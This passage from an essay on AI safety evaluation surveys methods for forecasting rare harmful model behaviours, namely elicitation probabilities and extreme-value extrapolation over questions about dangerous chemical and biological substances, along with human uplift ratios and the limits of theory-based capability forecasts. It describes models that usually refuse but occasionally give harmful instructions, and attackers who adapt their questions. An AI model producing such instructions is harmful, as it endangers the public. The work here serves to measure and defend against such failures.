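A different forecasting problem arises after training, because a model that behaves safely in a thousand test conversations may still do something dangerous in a million. To predict such failures, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that a question produces a harmful answer, rather than recording only whether it did. They call this the question's elicitation probability. A model's answers vary, so a question that it usually refuses may still produce harmful instructions once in many tries.

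The risk in a large deployment comes mostly from the few questions with the highest probabilities. Let pₙ be the level that one question in n exceeds. Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions

−log pₙ ≈ c · n^(−β),

where c and β are positive constants. Jones and colleagues estimate the constants from the ten riskiest questions in a small test and extend the curve to larger n.

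Suppose that the riskiest question in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The base-10 logarithm of the probability has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in the number of questions, the riskiest question in 100,000 has a chance of about 1 in 60. A developer who looked only at the answers to the 1,000 test questions would probably have seen nothing wrong.

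For their main test, Jones and colleagues used a language model to write 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to predict the highest probability among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent across all the sizes they tried. A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance, and theirs were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

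Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key term, the method correctly predicted 75 per cent of the time whether any question would have a probability above one half of producing such an answer. The largest simulated deployments were a thousand times the size of the test, and their questions always came from the same source, whereas real attackers change their questions when they learn what works.

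This method resembles the magnet example more closely than most forecasts of abilities do, because it measures a small response while the visible score is still zero and extrapolates from it using a curve that a mathematical theory supports. But it varies the number of questions put to one finished model, so it cannot forecast the next model unless someone can also predict how c and β change with training.

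### Predicting what people can do with a model

Many dangerous uses involve a person as well as a model. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define harmful uplift as the ratio

U = performance with the model / performance without it,

where people in the comparison group can still use ordinary tools such as web search. Trials with people take months, so they propose predicting U for a new model from its benchmark scores:

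U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + ... + βₙBₙ.

Here the B's are scores on public benchmarks, and the β's come from earlier trials. Developers would run a new trial only as a spot check or when the predicted uplift crossed a threshold. This proposal has not yet been fitted or tested.

There is little data for fitting a formula to predict U. The table of public trials in Vaccaro and colleagues contains nine values of U, ranging from 0.94 to 2.5, from five sets of trials, all on biological tasks. U can also differ between similar trials of the same model. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it was 2.1 in a trial from the model's system card but 1.5 in a later trial of the same kind. With so few results, a formula that combines several benchmarks could fit them all and still predict badly.

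A weighted sum of benchmark scores may also be the wrong kind of formula for U. If a model raises a person's success rate on each step of a task from 80 to 90 per cent, U is 1.8 for a task with five independent steps but about 43 for one with 32. The logarithm of U grows in proportion to the number of steps, so a formula for log U would suit such tasks better than one for U. If people succeed only with the model, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny, but a weighted sum of benchmark scores is always finite, so it cannot predict this case.

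### What solvable models can contribute

Evaluators can use the solvable models to decide what to measure. A flat average loss can hide a skill that affects few tokens, an average over steps can hide a chain that is almost complete, and an average over training runs can hide a split between successes and failures. Evaluators can address each problem by recording the parts separately. On The Last Ones, step counts distinguished models before any had finished.

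Counting steps and raising a probability to a power are elementary, and AISI counted steps without any theory of phase transitions. Calculations from physics add more when success on a single step may jump. In the parity experiments, the weights moved towards the solution while accuracy stayed at chance, so even testing each step separately could have given a warning too late. This is a reason to look for precursors inside the model, as Howe did for copying. But researchers understand copying much better than they understand how a model breaks into a computer network.

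Unknown skills are a more basic problem. Ganguli and colleagues pointed out that developers may not discover an ability until someone enters an input that calls for it, whereas every solvable model starts from a target the theorist has specified. Evaluators can partly avoid the problem by testing for a harmful outcome and leaving the method open, as AISI did in Zero Energy. Such a test shows whether a model can cause the harm, but it doesn't provide a list of component skills from which a theory could have predicted it.

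Post-training and tools create another difficulty, because people don't use the model as it came out of pretraining. The two checkpoints of Mythos Preview were versions of the same model. Defenders of forecasting can reply that developers know their own training methods. In the chess experiments, pretraining loss still predicted the final ranking when later training stayed the same. Developers can also treat the token budget as another control parameter and extrapolate along it, as others have done with hints and finetuning examples. Neither reply covers tools or training methods that haven't been invented yet.

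No solvable model has passed a forecasting test at frontier scale. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report by the research organisation RAND, describes a wider shortage of forecasts whose outcomes are known. It also calls for monitoring that can detect sudden changes as well as extend trends. Language models drafted most of the report, and researchers checked it. AISI's prediction about Zero Energy is valuable partly because it could fail. Its failure is not evidence against the physical theories, since none of them produced a competing prediction.

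A fairer test could begin with a simulation that has a known sequence of steps. Evaluators would record where each attempt by current models stops and how the success rate at each step changes with the budget. Before testing the next model, they would publish two forecasts of its completion rate, one based on the success rates at each step and the other on the trend in overall completion rates. The step-based forecast would have to be more accurate for several models in a row before a developer could reasonably base a safety margin on the theory.
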